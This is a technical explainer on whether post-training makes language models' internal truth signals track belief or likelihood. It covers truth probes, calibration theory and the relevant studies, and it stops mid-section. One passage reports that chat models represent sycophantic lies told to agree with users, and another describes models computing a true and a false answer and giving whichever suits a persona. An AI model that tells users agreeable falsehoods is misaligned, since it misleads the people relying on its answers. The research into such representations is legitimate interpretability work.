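# How RLHF and other post-training affect whether a language model's internal truth signals track likelihood

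## The question and the concepts it needs

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes a probability for each possible next word or piece of a word. During pretraining, the network learns to predict what comes next in an enormous body of text. During post-training, developers adjust it to work as an assistant that answers questions, follows instructions and declines some requests. Researchers have found internal signals in these networks that separate true statements from false ones. Pretraining rewards only predicting text, so these signals might track what people tend to write rather than what is true. It is an open question whether post-training turns them into something like the model's own degrees of belief.

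The popular belief that cracking one's knuckles causes arthritis is a good test case. It is false, as far as medicine can tell, but common in writing. *Knuckle cracking and hand osteoarthritis* (2011) compared 135 people whose X-rays showed hand osteoarthritis with 80 whose X-rays did not, and found no added risk from the habit, however long it had gone on. *Does knuckle popping lead to arthritis?* (2016), an evidence summary for family doctors, reaches the same conclusion. In *TruthfulQA* (2021), Lin, Hilton and Evans asked OpenAI's GPT-3, a leading model of the time, what happens to people who crack their knuckles a lot, and its answer was that they may develop arthritis.

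Lin and colleagues define an imitative falsehood as a false answer that has high likelihood on the text the model learned from. They wrote 817 questions to draw out such answers and found that, within a family of models, the largest were generally the least truthful. We would expect this if larger models are better at imitating their training text, including its misconceptions. But the researchers acknowledge that some of the errors may come from odd phrasing rather than imitation, because they had discarded draft questions that GPT-3 consistently got right.

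A model might represent only that "arthritis" is a good word to put somewhere after "knuckles". Or it might represent that people make the knuckle claim, or that people make it and doctors deny it. If the model answers the question correctly after post-training, the answer alone does not show whether the model now assesses the claim differently or assesses it exactly as before and has learned that assistants do not repeat old wives' tales.

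### From next-token prediction to a chat model

Language models work on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the tokens so far, the network assigns a probability to every candidate for the next one, and the probability of a whole string is the product of these steps:

$$P(t_1,\dots,t_n)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}P(t_i\mid t_1,\dots,t_{i-1})$$

This product is the string's *text likelihood*. Pretraining adjusts the network to give higher probability to the tokens that came next in the training text, whether or not the text is true. Each token in a forum post that repeats the knuckle myth counts as much as each token in a medical review that refutes it.

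A *base model* is a language model that has had this training and no other. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on post-training, compares a base model's output with that of a post-trained model. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", both models correctly named George W. Bush. The base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and plant breeders' rights, while the post-trained model gave Bush's dates in office and stopped.

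*Post-training* is all training after pretraining. A *chat model* (many papers say "instruct model") has been post-trained to act as an assistant. The usual first step is *supervised fine-tuning*, or SFT, which continues next-token training on example responses so the model learns the question-and-answer format. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF, people compare whole responses to the same prompt, a second network called a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and reinforcement learning then shifts the language model towards responses that the reward model scores highly. *Direct preference optimization*, or DPO, drops the reward model and trains the language model directly on the preference pairs, raising the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one. Many recent models also go through reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable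 answers, such as mathematics problems.

These methods can reward truth only indirectly, through training examples or raters' preferences. SFT teaches the model to imitate its examples, whether or not they are accurate. RLHF rewards the answers raters prefer, so it favours the correct answer about knuckle cracking when raters know the medical evidence and the myth when they share the misconception.

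### Reading truth from activations

As a language model processes a sentence, each layer computes a long list of numbers for each token. These numbers are the model's *activations*, and each list is a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. A *truth probe* is a small classifier that uses activations to sort true statements from false ones. Researchers train it separately, without changing the language model.

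Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, give a recipe that much later work follows. They collected simple statements with known truth values, such as "The city of Sevastopol is in Ukraine" (true) and "The city of Baghdad is in China" (false), and ran them through Meta's LLaMA-2 models. For the 13-billion-parameter model they recorded the activations at layer 15, over the punctuation mark that ends the sentence, where earlier tests suggested that the network gathers information about the statement as a whole. They then averaged the activations of the true statements, $\mu^{+}$, and of the false ones, $\mu^{-}$, and took the difference:

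$$\theta=\mu^{+}-\mu^{-},\qquad p(x)=\sigma(\theta^{\top}x)$$

Here $\theta$ is the *truth direction*, $x$ is the activation for a new statement after subtracting the dataset's average activation, and $\sigma$ is a function that maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. The further $x$ lies along $\theta$, the higher the score. Logistic regression is another way to find a direction.

The simplest way to grade a probe is by accuracy, the share of statements it puts on the right side of a cut-off. Marks and Tegmark trained probes on a random 80% of a dataset and tested them on the remaining 20%, or on other datasets. *Probe transfer* means testing a probe, without refitting it, on a dataset or model other than the one it was trained on. Transfer between models allows a direct comparison of a base model with its chat version. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) used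 it to compare base, SFT and fully post-trained models. If a direction from the base model still separates true statements from false ones in the chat model, the two models share at least that part of their internal representation.

Accuracy depends on where the cut-off lies. A second measure, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve or *AUROC*, does not. If $C^{+}$ is the score of a randomly chosen true statement and $C^{-}$ that of a randomly chosen false one, then

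$$\mathrm{AUROC}=P(C^{+}>C^{-})+\tfrac{1}{2}P(C^{+}=C^{-})$$

Suppose a probe gives three true statements scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and two false ones scores of 0.6 and 0.1. There are six true–false pairs, and the true statement scores higher in five of them, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing yields 0.5 and perfect ordering yields 1. A value well below 0.5 means the probe tends to score false statements above true ones.

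A probe can score well without reading truth. Marks and Tegmark use "truth" to mean the factuality of simple, uncontroversial statements, and they note that their data cannot separate it from being widely believed. True statements about cities are also widely believed, but so is the false claim that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis, and a probe that rates that claim as true might be accurately reading popular opinion. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) similarly cautions that on plausible-sounding falsehoods, a truth probe may track coherence or likelihood instead of belief.

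### Calibration

A forecaster is *calibrated* if her confidence agrees with her record: of the answers she holds at 70%, about 70% turn out right. The usual summary for neural networks, which *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) sets out, is the *expected calibration error*, or ECE. One sorts $n$ answers into groups $B_1,\dots,B_M$ by confidence, finds the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each group, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the group's size:

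$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m)-\mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

With 100 answers in three groups the sum might run as follows.

| Average confidence | Answers | Correct | Accuracy | Gap | Gap × share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 50 | 40 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| 0.7 | 30 | 21 | 0.7 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 6 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.04 |

The ECE is 0.09, so confidence misses accuracy by nine percentage points on average.

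Calibration and AUROC measure different things, as *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) argues about confidence scores in general. A model that is right on 60% of questions and gives every answer a confidence of 0.6 has an ECE of zero, but its AUROC is 0.5 because its confidence can't separate right answers from wrong ones. If it instead gave 0.99 to each right answer and 0.98 to each wrong one, its AUROC would be 1 and its ECE nearly 0.4. Most truth-probe results are reported as accuracy or AUROC, which measure how well a signal separates true statements from false ones, not whether its size is meaningful as a degree of confidence. Nothing in the recipe makes the squeezed score $p(x)$ a probability, even though it looks like one.

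### Three things that "likelihood" can mean

In the statement that a model finds the arthritis claim "likely", the word "likely" could refer to any of three quantities, and conflating them causes a good deal of confusion in this area.

Text likelihood is the probability of a particular string of words. It is tiny for any given sentence, and it changes with length and phrasing even when the facts stay the same. It also does not measure whether writers endorse a claim. An article debunking the myth that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis will normally state the myth first, so the sentence could be likely even in a body of text where every author rejects it.

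*Answer probability* belongs to an answer to a question, in whatever words. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, point out that a model asked for the capital of France might reply "Paris", "It's Paris" or a full sentence, and that its probability for the answer is the sum over all of these:

$$P(\text{answer } k\mid x)=\sum_{z\,:\,B_x(z)=k}P(z\mid x)$$

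Here $x$ is the question, $z$ runs over possible responses, and $B_x$ assigns each response to the answer it expresses. In practice, one estimates the answer probability by sampling many responses and counting how many express that answer. If 70% of a model's responses to the knuckle question amount to "yes, it causes arthritis", the probability of that answer is 0.7, even though no single wording has a probability near 0.7. The answer probability also depends on the prompt. The same question could produce a different split in a medical examination than on a page of household tips.

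The remaining quantity is the probability that the answer is correct, given the evidence. A reader of the medical literature might put this at 0.05 for the knuckle claim. Calibration relates answer probability to correctness only across a set of questions. A perfectly calibrated model can therefore assign 0.7 to the arthritis answer if it is right on 70% of the questions where it assigns 0.7 to its top answer. The knuckle question would be among the 30% it gets wrong.

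An agent's own estimate of how probable a proposition is, as a number from 0 to 1, is its *credence*: the degree to which it believes the proposition. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are language models rational?*, stress that next-token probabilities are not credences as they stand, since they attach to tokens and concern what will appear in a text. They propose a bridge. Ask the model whether $p$ is the case, add up the probabilities of all the ways of assenting, $as(p)$, and of dissenting, $ds(p)$, and take the ratio:

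$$cr(p)=\frac{as(p)}{as(p)+ds(p)}$$

If "yes" and its equivalents get 0.45, "no" and its equivalents 0.15, and evasions the rest, the credence is 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.15) = 0.75. This is an answer probability with the evasions removed, and one can compute it for a base model as well as a chat model. Hofweber and colleagues offer it as a measure of strength of belief, on the assumption that the model has beliefs. A *stated confidence*, such as "I'm 90% sure" written out in a response, is a different measure and need not match any of these numbers.

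### Two hypotheses

The idea that post-training changes the style of a text model's output may be called the style hypothesis. It is closest to the superficial alignment hypothesis, the view that a model learns nearly all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining and that later training teaches it which formats to use with people. In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) argue that this view is too vague to test. They replace it with a measurable claim: given a pretrained model, very short programs are enough to reach good performance on many hard tasks. For some tasks, 151 kilobytes was enough. Lambert rejects the original hypothesis because reinforcement learning can teach a base model long chains of reasoning that raise its scores across many tests, and because developers now spend a growing share of their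 computing power on post-training. Both sides are arguing about abilities, which are a separate matter from belief, and a small change to a network could still alter which internal signal governs its answers.

The credence hypothesis is that post-training can produce a system with credences of its own. Hofweber and colleagues argue that a base model's internal states are not beliefs, because they are defective only if they predict text badly, whereas a belief is defective if it is false. Once training rewards truthful answers, they argue, those states can be held to the standard of truth too, and so become beliefs. They concede that human feedback may only train the model to match what raters think is true.

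If the style hypothesis is right, post-training should change the model's tone, its format and which answer it gives. It should also change answer probabilities in whatever direction the reward favours, without generally making them more accurate. A probe trained on the base model should work about as well in the chat model and give the arthritis claim much the same score in both. The truth signal should depend on text likelihood or common opinion as much as it did before post-training.

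The credence hypothesis predicts that a chat model's confidence in a claim and its confidence in the claim's denial will sum to about one. Its confidence should also stay steady when the claim is reworded, and rise and fall with accuracy. Inside the network, the truth signal should depend less on familiar phrasing than it did in the base model, vary in degree with the evidence, and help determine the model's answers. The score for the arthritis claim should fall, while the scores for equally familiar true claims should stay high.

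Some results that look decisive have more than one explanation. Nakkiran and colleagues found that instruction tuning with reinforcement learning systematically breaks the calibration of answer probabilities. This seems to be evidence against credences, but training that rewards the preferred answer could make a model give that answer every time even if its internal confidence remains moderate, just as a person who is 70% sure may name her best guess every time she is asked. Successful probe transfer is also ambiguous. It fits the style hypothesis, but it fits equally well the hypothesis that pretraining had already built a truth signal and post-training made use of it. There is evidence that such a signal is distinct from text likelihood.

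The two hypotheses are not the only possibilities. Post-training might create credences about the subjects on which it rewards accuracy and leave the rest of the model's knowledge unchanged, or it might preserve one part of the truth signal and rearrange another. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) report a mixed result of this kind in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*. Chat models still have directions that separate true from false across many subjects, but their representation of lies told to agree with a user is further from other kinds of falsehood than it is in base models.

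## What a truth probe reads in a pretrained model

Base models have an internal signal that separates true statements from false ones even where the false ones are more probable as text, so a truth signal in a chat model need not come from post-training. Such cases matter because true sentences are often more probable than false ones, and a probe that detected only probability could still sort most simple statements correctly. However, the leading explanations of the signal's origin treat it as an aid to predicting text, and it shifts with the surrounding text in ways that a settled judgement about the facts would not.

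### Separating truth from likely text

The word "not" makes it easy to separate truth from probability. LLaMA-2-70B rates "France" as the most probable country to follow "The city of Paris is not in", although "France" makes the sentence false. Marks and Tegmark measured the correlation between the truth of a statement and the log probability that this model assigned to it. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two rise and fall together, and −1 that they move in exactly opposite directions.

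| Statements | A true example | Correlation of truth with log probability |
|---|---|---|
| Cities | "The city of Sevastopol is in Ukraine" | 0.85 |
| Negated cities | "The city of Baghdad is not in China" | −0.63 |
| Spanish–English translations | "The Spanish word 'imaginar' means 'to imagine'" | 0.95 |
| Negated translations | "The Spanish word 'nariz' does not mean 'giraffe'" | −0.89 |

They also built a control dataset, *likely*, that has nothing to do with facts. It contains 10,000 snippets of up to 100 tokens that LLaMA-13B generated, each ending in either the most probable next token or the 100th most probable. One of the improbable snippets is a programming question that ends "I have installed python 3.7 together". They trained a probe on these snippets with the same difference-in-means method as their truth probes, subtracting the average activation of the improbable snippets from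 that of the probable ones.

Truth probes appear to detect more than text likelihood, because this likelihood probe performed differently from them. It was accurate on the Spanish translations, where truth and probability nearly coincide, but it did worse than guessing on datasets where they are opposed. Truth probes on the 13B and 70B models generally transferred well across datasets. Those trained only on comparisons of two numbers, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four", classified more than 95% of the Spanish translations correctly.

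Negated statements are a harder test than translations, because a likelihood probe also does well on translations. Probes trained on city statements together with their negations did better on negated translations than probes trained on the positive statements alone. This is probably because positive statements alone don't separate truth from close association. Beijing and China are closely associated whether a sentence asserts or denies that Beijing is in China.

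The activations of LLaMA-2-13B fit this explanation. In its early layers, true and false statements about cities separate along one direction and their negated versions separate along the opposite one, as expected if the network had so far computed only association. In later layers, the two directions become perpendicular and then align. Model size has a similar effect. "Larger than" and "smaller than" statements separate in opposite directions in the 13B model but in the same direction in the 70B model. A probe trained on one narrow dataset may therefore be measuring association, particularly in a small model or an early layer.

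A probe can also find information that has no influence on what the model writes. To check this, Marks and Tegmark gave the models two translations labelled TRUE or FALSE, followed by a third for the model to label. When the third was false, they added the truth direction to the activations at the end of the statement, scaled so that it would turn the average false statement into the average true one. They then computed

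$$\text{effect}=\frac{D_{\text{shifted}}-D_{\text{false}}}{D_{\text{true}}-D_{\text{false}}}$$

where $D$ is the average of $P(\text{TRUE})-P(\text{FALSE})$. An effect of 0 means that the shift did nothing, and 1 means that the model labelled false statements TRUE as confidently as it did real truths. The direction from cities and their negations scored 0.85 in the 13B model and 0.81 in the 70B model.

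The choice of training method made a large difference here. Logistic regression classified translations about as accurately, but in the 13B model its direction had an effect of only 0.33. Marks and Tegmark suggest that logistic regression tilts its direction to reduce interference from other features, which helps it classify but moves it away from the line along which truth itself varies. They make a similar correction to their own probe when testing it on held-out statements from its training dataset, using the score

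$$p(x)=\sigma(\theta^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}x)$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the activations within the true and false groups. For other datasets, and for interventions, they use the plain difference.

The likelihood direction also had a surprisingly strong effect, 0.70 in the 13B model and 0.68 in the 70B model. It was much weaker at making the 70B model reject true statements, at 0.27 against 0.95 for the truth direction. Its success may be due to truth and likelihood matching almost perfectly in the translations used for the test, but Marks and Tegmark list it among the questions they couldn't answer. The interventions are good evidence that the truth direction influences the model's answers, but the main evidence that it is distinct from likelihood comes from the negated statements.

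Even the negated statements cannot distinguish truth from popular opinion, because adding "not" to a sentence reverses both whether it is true and whether people would agree with it.

It is also unclear how far the findings extend beyond the LLaMA-2 family. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) disputes that every language model has a consistent truth direction, but finds that simple probes are enough to locate one where it exists. Across 16 models, *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) found that the direction for "true" is not the exact opposite of the direction for "false", so a single line from false to true is a simplification. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, found that truth directions vary widely between layers and emerge in earlier layers for factual statements than for reasoning tasks. Even a simple instruction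 to judge correctness changed the directions and how well probes generalised. A difference between a base model and its chat version could therefore come from the layer or the prompt, unless researchers hold both fixed.

### Why predicting text would produce a truth signal

Pretraining text has no labels marking which statements are true. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a truth signal can arise anyway because false statements tend to appear together. A page that calls the moon landing a hoax is more likely than most to later say that the Earth is flat. A model that can detect whether the text so far is reliable will therefore predict what comes next more accurately.

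Their evidence that falsehoods cluster comes from 2,913 news articles in which annotators had labelled whether each event was certain to have happened. About 2.1% of the mentions with a definite label were negative, and two mentions from the same article were both negative about twice as often as expected by chance. This is weak support, since the labels describe events and not the writer's accuracy. If a reporter correctly writes that a strike and a march did not take place, both mentions are labelled negative even though both statements are true.

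The main argument relies on a tiny transformer trained on artificial data designed to satisfy the hypothesis. Every training example is a sequence of four tokens, $x\,y\,x'\,y'$. The tokens $x$ and $x'$ stand for subjects, such as "the capital of France", and $y$ and $y'$ for attributes, such as "Paris". Each subject $x$ has one correct attribute, $g(x)$. With probability $\rho$ an example is reliable, meaning both attributes are correct, and otherwise both are random.

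Suppose that a model has memorised the correct attributes and now has to predict $y'$. If it ignores the first pair, the best it can do is give the correct attribute the probability

$$P(y'=g(x'))=\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{|\mathcal{A}|}$$

where $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of possible attributes. If it instead checks whether $y$ was the correct attribute for $x$, it can predict $g(x')$ with near certainty after a match and spread its probability evenly after a mismatch. With many possible attributes, checking lowers the average prediction loss by

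$$H_2(\rho)=-\rho\log_2\rho-(1-\rho)\log_2(1-\rho)$$

The gain is largest, at one bit per prediction, when half the examples are reliable. It falls to about 0.08 bits when 99% are reliable, but training favors any reduction in loss, however small.

The simplest version of the toy model has a single attention layer, which averages information from the tokens so far. Over the course of training, the layer's weights come to transform subjects and attributes as follows:

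$$x\mapsto-\alpha_1 e_x+\beta_1 u_{g(x)},\qquad y\mapsto\alpha_2 e_{g^{-1}(y)}-\beta_2 u_y$$

Here $e$ is a token's vector as an input, $u$ is its vector as a possible output, and all the coefficients are positive. The subject "capital of France" adds "Paris" and subtracts itself, while the attribute "Paris" adds "capital of France" and subtracts itself. When the two occur together, their contributions largely cancel and leave a short vector. The contributions do not cancel when "capital of France" occurs with "Rome", so the squared length of the vector is greater by $2\alpha_1\alpha_2+2\beta_1\beta_2$.

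Layer normalisation, a standard transformer operation, then rescales every vector to the same length. After a true pair the vector is short, so rescaling enlarges everything else in it, including the prediction for the second subject, and the model gives the correct attribute a high probability. After a false pair the vector is longer, so the prediction ends up smaller and the model spreads its probability more evenly.

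This rescaling also creates a truth direction. Each vector has a component that marks its position in the sequence and is the same for true and false pairs. If that component is 1, rescaling turns it into 0.5 in a vector of length 2 and 0.25 in a vector of length 4. A linear probe can therefore tell true pairs from false ones using this component alone. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that, without normalisation, no linear probe could separate them at the first attribute in this model.

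In a fuller version, with all the weights trainable and 99% of the examples reliable, the model memorised the correct attributes within 1,000 batches. At that stage it predicted them confidently even after a false pair. The truth signal appeared abruptly after about 7,500 batches, and around then the model began to give the correct attribute a lower probability after a false pair. The signal still emerged when 99.9% of the examples were reliable, but not when all of them were, because there was then nothing for it to predict.

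Ravfogel and colleagues looked for the same pattern in EleutherAI's Pythia-6.9B, a language model with released copies from many stages of pretraining. They put a factual statement after a context of either true or false statements and took three measurements.

| Training step | Facts completed correctly | AUROC of a probe for whether the context is true | Extra uncertainty after a false context (entropy) |
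|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.6% | 0.47 | 0.005 |
| 3,000 | 24.2% | 0.59 | 0.219 |
| 20,000 | 65.5% | 0.75 | 0.355 |
| 60,000 | 77.2% | 0.80 | 0.421 |
| 143,000 | 87.5% | 0.83 | 0.518 |

Memorisation jumps early, while the truth signal and the extra uncertainty grow more steadily. The phases overlap much more than in the toy model, perhaps because new facts appear throughout a real model's training. The researchers found no evidence that layer normalisation creates the signal in Pythia, where it builds gradually over many layers. The toy model shows that next-token prediction can produce a truth direction, but the mechanism in large models is probably different.

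One prediction of the hypothesis holds in a larger model. Meta's Llama 3 8B gave the correct completion of a factual statement a probability 4.55 times lower after two false sentences than after two true ones. Adding the truth direction to the activations at layer 11 tended to raise the probability again, even with the false sentences still in the prompt. The direction is evidently related to how the model adjusts to unreliable text.

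"Truth" in the toy world means whichever attribute occurs most often with a subject. If most pretraining text about knuckle cracking said that it causes arthritis, a network that worked this way would treat the myth as true and a medical review that denied it as unreliable.

### Reliable and unreliable writers

Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) offer a related explanation in *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*. They suggest that writers who tend to be right share other features, such as a formal style or agreement on certain facts, and they call a group of such writers a persona. A model that infers from a passage which persona is writing can predict what that writer will say about other subjects too. Style may be enough to identify the persona, whereas the toy model has no style to go on and has to check the facts.

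To test this, Joshi and colleagues gave TruthfulQA questions to Alpaca, a LLaMA model fine-tuned to follow instructions, and recorded its activations before it began answering. A linear probe on these activations predicted whether the answer would be truthful better than guessing would, with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) that peaked at about 65%. Since there was no answer yet, the probe probably relied on the style of the question or a false assumption in it. The effect is modest, and because Alpaca had already had some post-training, the experiment doesn't show what a base model represents.

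Joshi and colleagues then fine-tuned Alpaca on truthful answers to some of the questions. According to an automated judge, this raised the share of truthful answers on the remaining questions from 39% to 74%. Fine-tuning on untruthful answers lowered it to 10%, and fine-tuning on ordinary trivia or search questions did not improve it. The facts in the training questions could not help with the test questions, so the training must have changed something more general. They take this to be the persona, but acknowledge that the model may simply have learned to answer "no", which is often right because many TruthfulQA questions contain a false assumption.

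Their cleanest evidence comes from small transformers trained from scratch on arithmetic. Each equation begins with the name of the agent who wrote it, and each operator has a true and a false meaning. For example, if an operator's true meaning is addition and its false meaning is subtraction, a truthful agent applies it to 3 and 2 and gets 5, while an untruthful agent gets 1. In one version of the training data, two agents used the true meaning at least 80% of the time for every operator, and two others used it at most 20% of the time. In the other version, each agent was truthful about a different set of operators, so no group of agents was generally reliable. Probes were better at predicting whether the model would answer truthfully in the version with a reliable group, even for operators the probes had not been trained on.

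The activations also contained both the true and the false answer. For an untruthful agent, before the model had completed the equation, linear probes recovered the true answer 93% of the time and the false answer 96% of the time. Control probes for the answer to an unrelated operation reached only 48% and 25%. The model seems to have computed both answers, with the agent's identity determining which one it gave. Joshi and colleagues point out that this could help explain why fine-tuning makes models more truthful, since it would only need to change which answer the model gives. That is close to the style hypothesis, although a small transformer doing arithmetic is very different from a large language model.

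Neither explanation requires pretraining to favour the truth as such, and some evidence suggests that it does not. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) trained models from scratch on mathematics problems that each appeared once with a correct solution and once with an error. A model that only reproduced these frequencies would give half its probability to the correct solution and half to all the possible errors combined. When the errors were random, a model with 86 million parameters gave the correct solutions 59.0%, a mild preference. This fell to 48.8% when the errors all followed one consistent false rule, and the small shortfall from half was due to the lengths of the solutions.

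In a similar experiment with models of up to 3 billion parameters, the correct solutions again got about half when the errors were consistent. One false rule of a different design did slightly worse than the truth, so consistency isn't the only thing that matters. Krestnikov measured the probabilities of solutions and did not probe activations, so the results are evidence of what pretraining favours and only indirectly of what truth probes read. The knuckle myth is more like the consistent errors than the random ones, because the people who repeat it all name the same disease.

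A base model could represent truth as a property of texts that helps it predict how they continue, just as an editor who can tell a tabloid health column from a medical journal can predict what each will say about knuckles without having a view of her own. Finding a truth direction in a base model is therefore not enough to show that the model has a credence, though it doesn't rule one out. The toy model has to store the correct attributes before it can check a text against them, and a large model might predict reliable writers best by working out what is true.

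### How context moves the signal

If the truth signal is there to help predict text, it should respond to the text around it. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, measured how much it does by training probes on prompts without premises, then adding premises to see how the score for a hypothesis changed. One of their examples asks whether New York has its shortest period of daylight in December or June. The premises are that New York is in the northern hemisphere and that December is winter there, and one possible hypothesis is that the answer "June" is correct.

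A credence should change in response to evidence, and relevant premises moved the probe's scores in the right direction. For a logistic-regression probe on Llama 2 7B, the average score was 0.50 without premises, 0.78 when the premises supported the hypothesis, and 0.24 when they contradicted it.

Irrelevant text should have made no difference. To test this, Schouten and colleagues replaced the premises with random characters or with unrelated statements and compared the size of the resulting change with the effect of the real premises:

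$$E=\left|\frac{p(h\text{ after irrelevant text})-p(h)}{p(h\text{ after relevant premises})-p(h)}\right|$$

A value of 1 means that irrelevant text moves the score as much as relevant evidence does. The same probe scored 1.04 for random characters and 0.90 for unrelated statements. A difference-in-means probe did somewhat better, at 0.68 and 0.79. Training the probes on prompts that included premises reduced both methods' errors to between 0.5 and 0.6, which is still more than half the effect of relevant evidence. The measure ignores the direction of the change, so some of the error may be noise that would cancel out over many statements. But a probe's score for a single statement could still depend heavily on irrelevant text.

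The researchers also labeled the premises incorrect in the prompt. This label would give a reader who trusted the prompt less reason to accept a hypothesis that the premises supported, while a reader who relied on her own knowledge would ignore it. The probe's score fell between these two responses, averaging 0.59, compared with 0.78 with affirmed premises and 0.50 with no premises.

In Llama 2 13B, they then left the text unchanged and moved the internal representation of affirmed premises along the truth direction, towards "false". This lowered the scores of hypotheses that followed from the premises by up to about ten percentage points and raised the scores of hypotheses that the premises contradicted. The model's assessment of one statement therefore affects its assessment of the next. We would expect this if the model were tracking whether a text is reliable, but also if it were reasoning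 from the premises.

Context also affects the truth signals of chat models. *How Context Shapes Truth* (Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma, 2026) compared the truth directions of four instruction-tuned models with and without a passage of context. Passages that contradicted what the models had learned in training turned the direction further than passages that agreed with it. These changes did not consistently match changes in the probabilities of the answers "True" and "False". *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) found, by replaying scripted conversations, that the signal can reverse over a longer exchange.

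Schouten and colleagues directly compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of one open model, OLMo 7B. In the later layers, the instruction-tuned version's probe scores depended more on whether the prompt affirmed or denied a premise. The researchers suggest that instruction tuning makes a model more likely to represent earlier assertions as true, even when they conflict with its own assessment. If the same is true of other models, instruction tuning ties the truth signal more closely to what the conversation has already asserted, which is the opposite of what we would expect under the credence hypothesis.

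## Why next-token training produces calibrated answers

A base model's probabilities for its answers are also informative about whether those answers are true. Nakkiran and colleagues found that when a base model gives the same answer in about 70% of its responses to a question, such answers are right about 70% of the time, even though calibration is not an explicit goal of pretraining. They explain this calibration as a by-product of predicting text well. If they are right, a calibrated model must be able to predict what it is about to answer, but it doesn't need to assess whether the answer is true.

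### Confidence in an answer, however worded

Earlier studies had found that base models were calibrated on multiple-choice questions, where a single token (A, B, C or D) is the whole answer. For open questions, Nakkiran and colleagues had to implement $B_x$, the function that assigns each response to the answer it expresses. They used a simple text-matching rule for bare numerical answers and had another language model extract the core answer from full sentences. On trivia questions, that model also judged whether two answers agreed, so that "Seattle, WA" and "Seattle" counted as the same answer.

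The answer probabilities for a question $x$ form a distribution, $\pi_x$. The most probable answer is $k^*$, and its probability $\pi_x(k^*)$ is the model's *semantic confidence*. A model is *semantically calibrated* on a set of questions if, for every level of confidence $v$,

$$P\bigl(B_x(y)=k^*\mid \pi_x(k^*)=v\bigr)=v$$

where $y$ is the reference answer to the question. This condition covers only the top answer. If a model gives "arthritis" 70% and "nothing happens" 25%, the condition does not imply that runners-up with 25% are right a quarter of the time. Nakkiran and colleagues think that calibration of the whole distribution is too much to expect, because there are too many possible corrections for a model to learn them all from data.

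### What overconfidence costs

In pretraining, the loss on a text is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave it. Take a set of questions on which a model gives its top answer 70% but is right only 60% of the time. If we treat all other answers as one class, its expected loss, measured in nats (the unit for natural logarithms), is

$$-0.6\ln 0.7-0.4\ln 0.3\approx 0.696$$

Lowering its confidence to 60% would reduce this to

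$$-0.6\ln 0.6-0.4\ln 0.4\approx 0.673$$

The model can make this change without learning any new facts. It multiplies the probability of every wording of its top answer by the same factor, here about 0.64, then rescales all the probabilities to sum to one. Wordings of the same answer keep their relative probabilities, so the reduction of 0.023 nats is the entire effect on the loss.

Nakkiran and colleagues consider all reweightings of this kind, where the factor may depend only on the model's confidence. They prove that a model is perfectly calibrated if and only if none of these reweightings would lower its expected loss. The theorem holds for any way of grouping responses, including by meaning.

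The proof comes down to the slope of a curve. Let $v$ be the model's confidence on a set of questions, $a$ its accuracy and $e^{\tau}$ the factor applied to the top answer. The expected loss is then

$$L(\tau)=\ln\bigl(1-v+v e^{\tau}\bigr)-a\tau+\text{constant},\qquad L'(0)=v-a$$

If confidence exceeds accuracy, the slope at $\tau=0$ is positive, so a slightly smaller factor lowers the loss. If accuracy exceeds confidence, the slope is negative, so a slightly larger factor lowers it. If they are equal, the slope is zero, and because the curve is bowl-shaped, no other factor gives a lower loss. Since the factor can differ at each level of confidence, the loss is minimized only if confidence equals accuracy at every level.

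A more general version of the theorem covers models that are only close to calibrated. Small errors add very little to the loss. Correcting 61% to 60% in the example would lower the expected loss by only about 0.0002 nats. Pretraining therefore puts much less pressure on small errors than on large ones.

### From the theorem to a trained model

The theorem does not show that any actual model is calibrated. The full explanation has three steps, and only the last has a complete proof.

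| Step | Support |
|---|---|
| A model that can predict its own answers can easily learn to reweight them | Proof that the reweighting needs only a small extra calculation, but not that training would find it |
| Pretraining leaves no reweighting that is easy to learn and would lower the loss | Assumption, with proofs of weaker claims |
| A model with no such reweighting left is calibrated | Proof |

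The first step is not obvious, because a language model chooses one token at a time and cannot directly adjust the probability of a whole answer. Suppose it gives the arthritis answer 70% and would do better to give it 60%. For each possible next token $z_i$, let $g_i$ be the probability that the response will end up giving the top answer if it continues with that token. The reweighted probability of the token is then

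$$P_{\text{new}}(z_i\mid x,z_{<i})\;\propto\;P(z_i\mid x,z_{<i})\,\bigl[1+(e^{\tau}-1)\,g_i\bigr]$$

where $z_{<i}$ stands for the response so far. A response might open with "Arthritis", which commits it to that answer, with "Nothing", which commits it to the opposite, or with "It", which could go either way and leads to arthritis 70% of the time. After rescaling, "Arthritis" loses a seventh of its probability, "Nothing" gains a third and "It" stays the same, with the rest of the adjustment coming later in the sentence. To do this, the model has to register before it writes anything how likely each opening is to end in arthritis. Whether knuckle cracking really causes arthritis doesn't enter the calculation.

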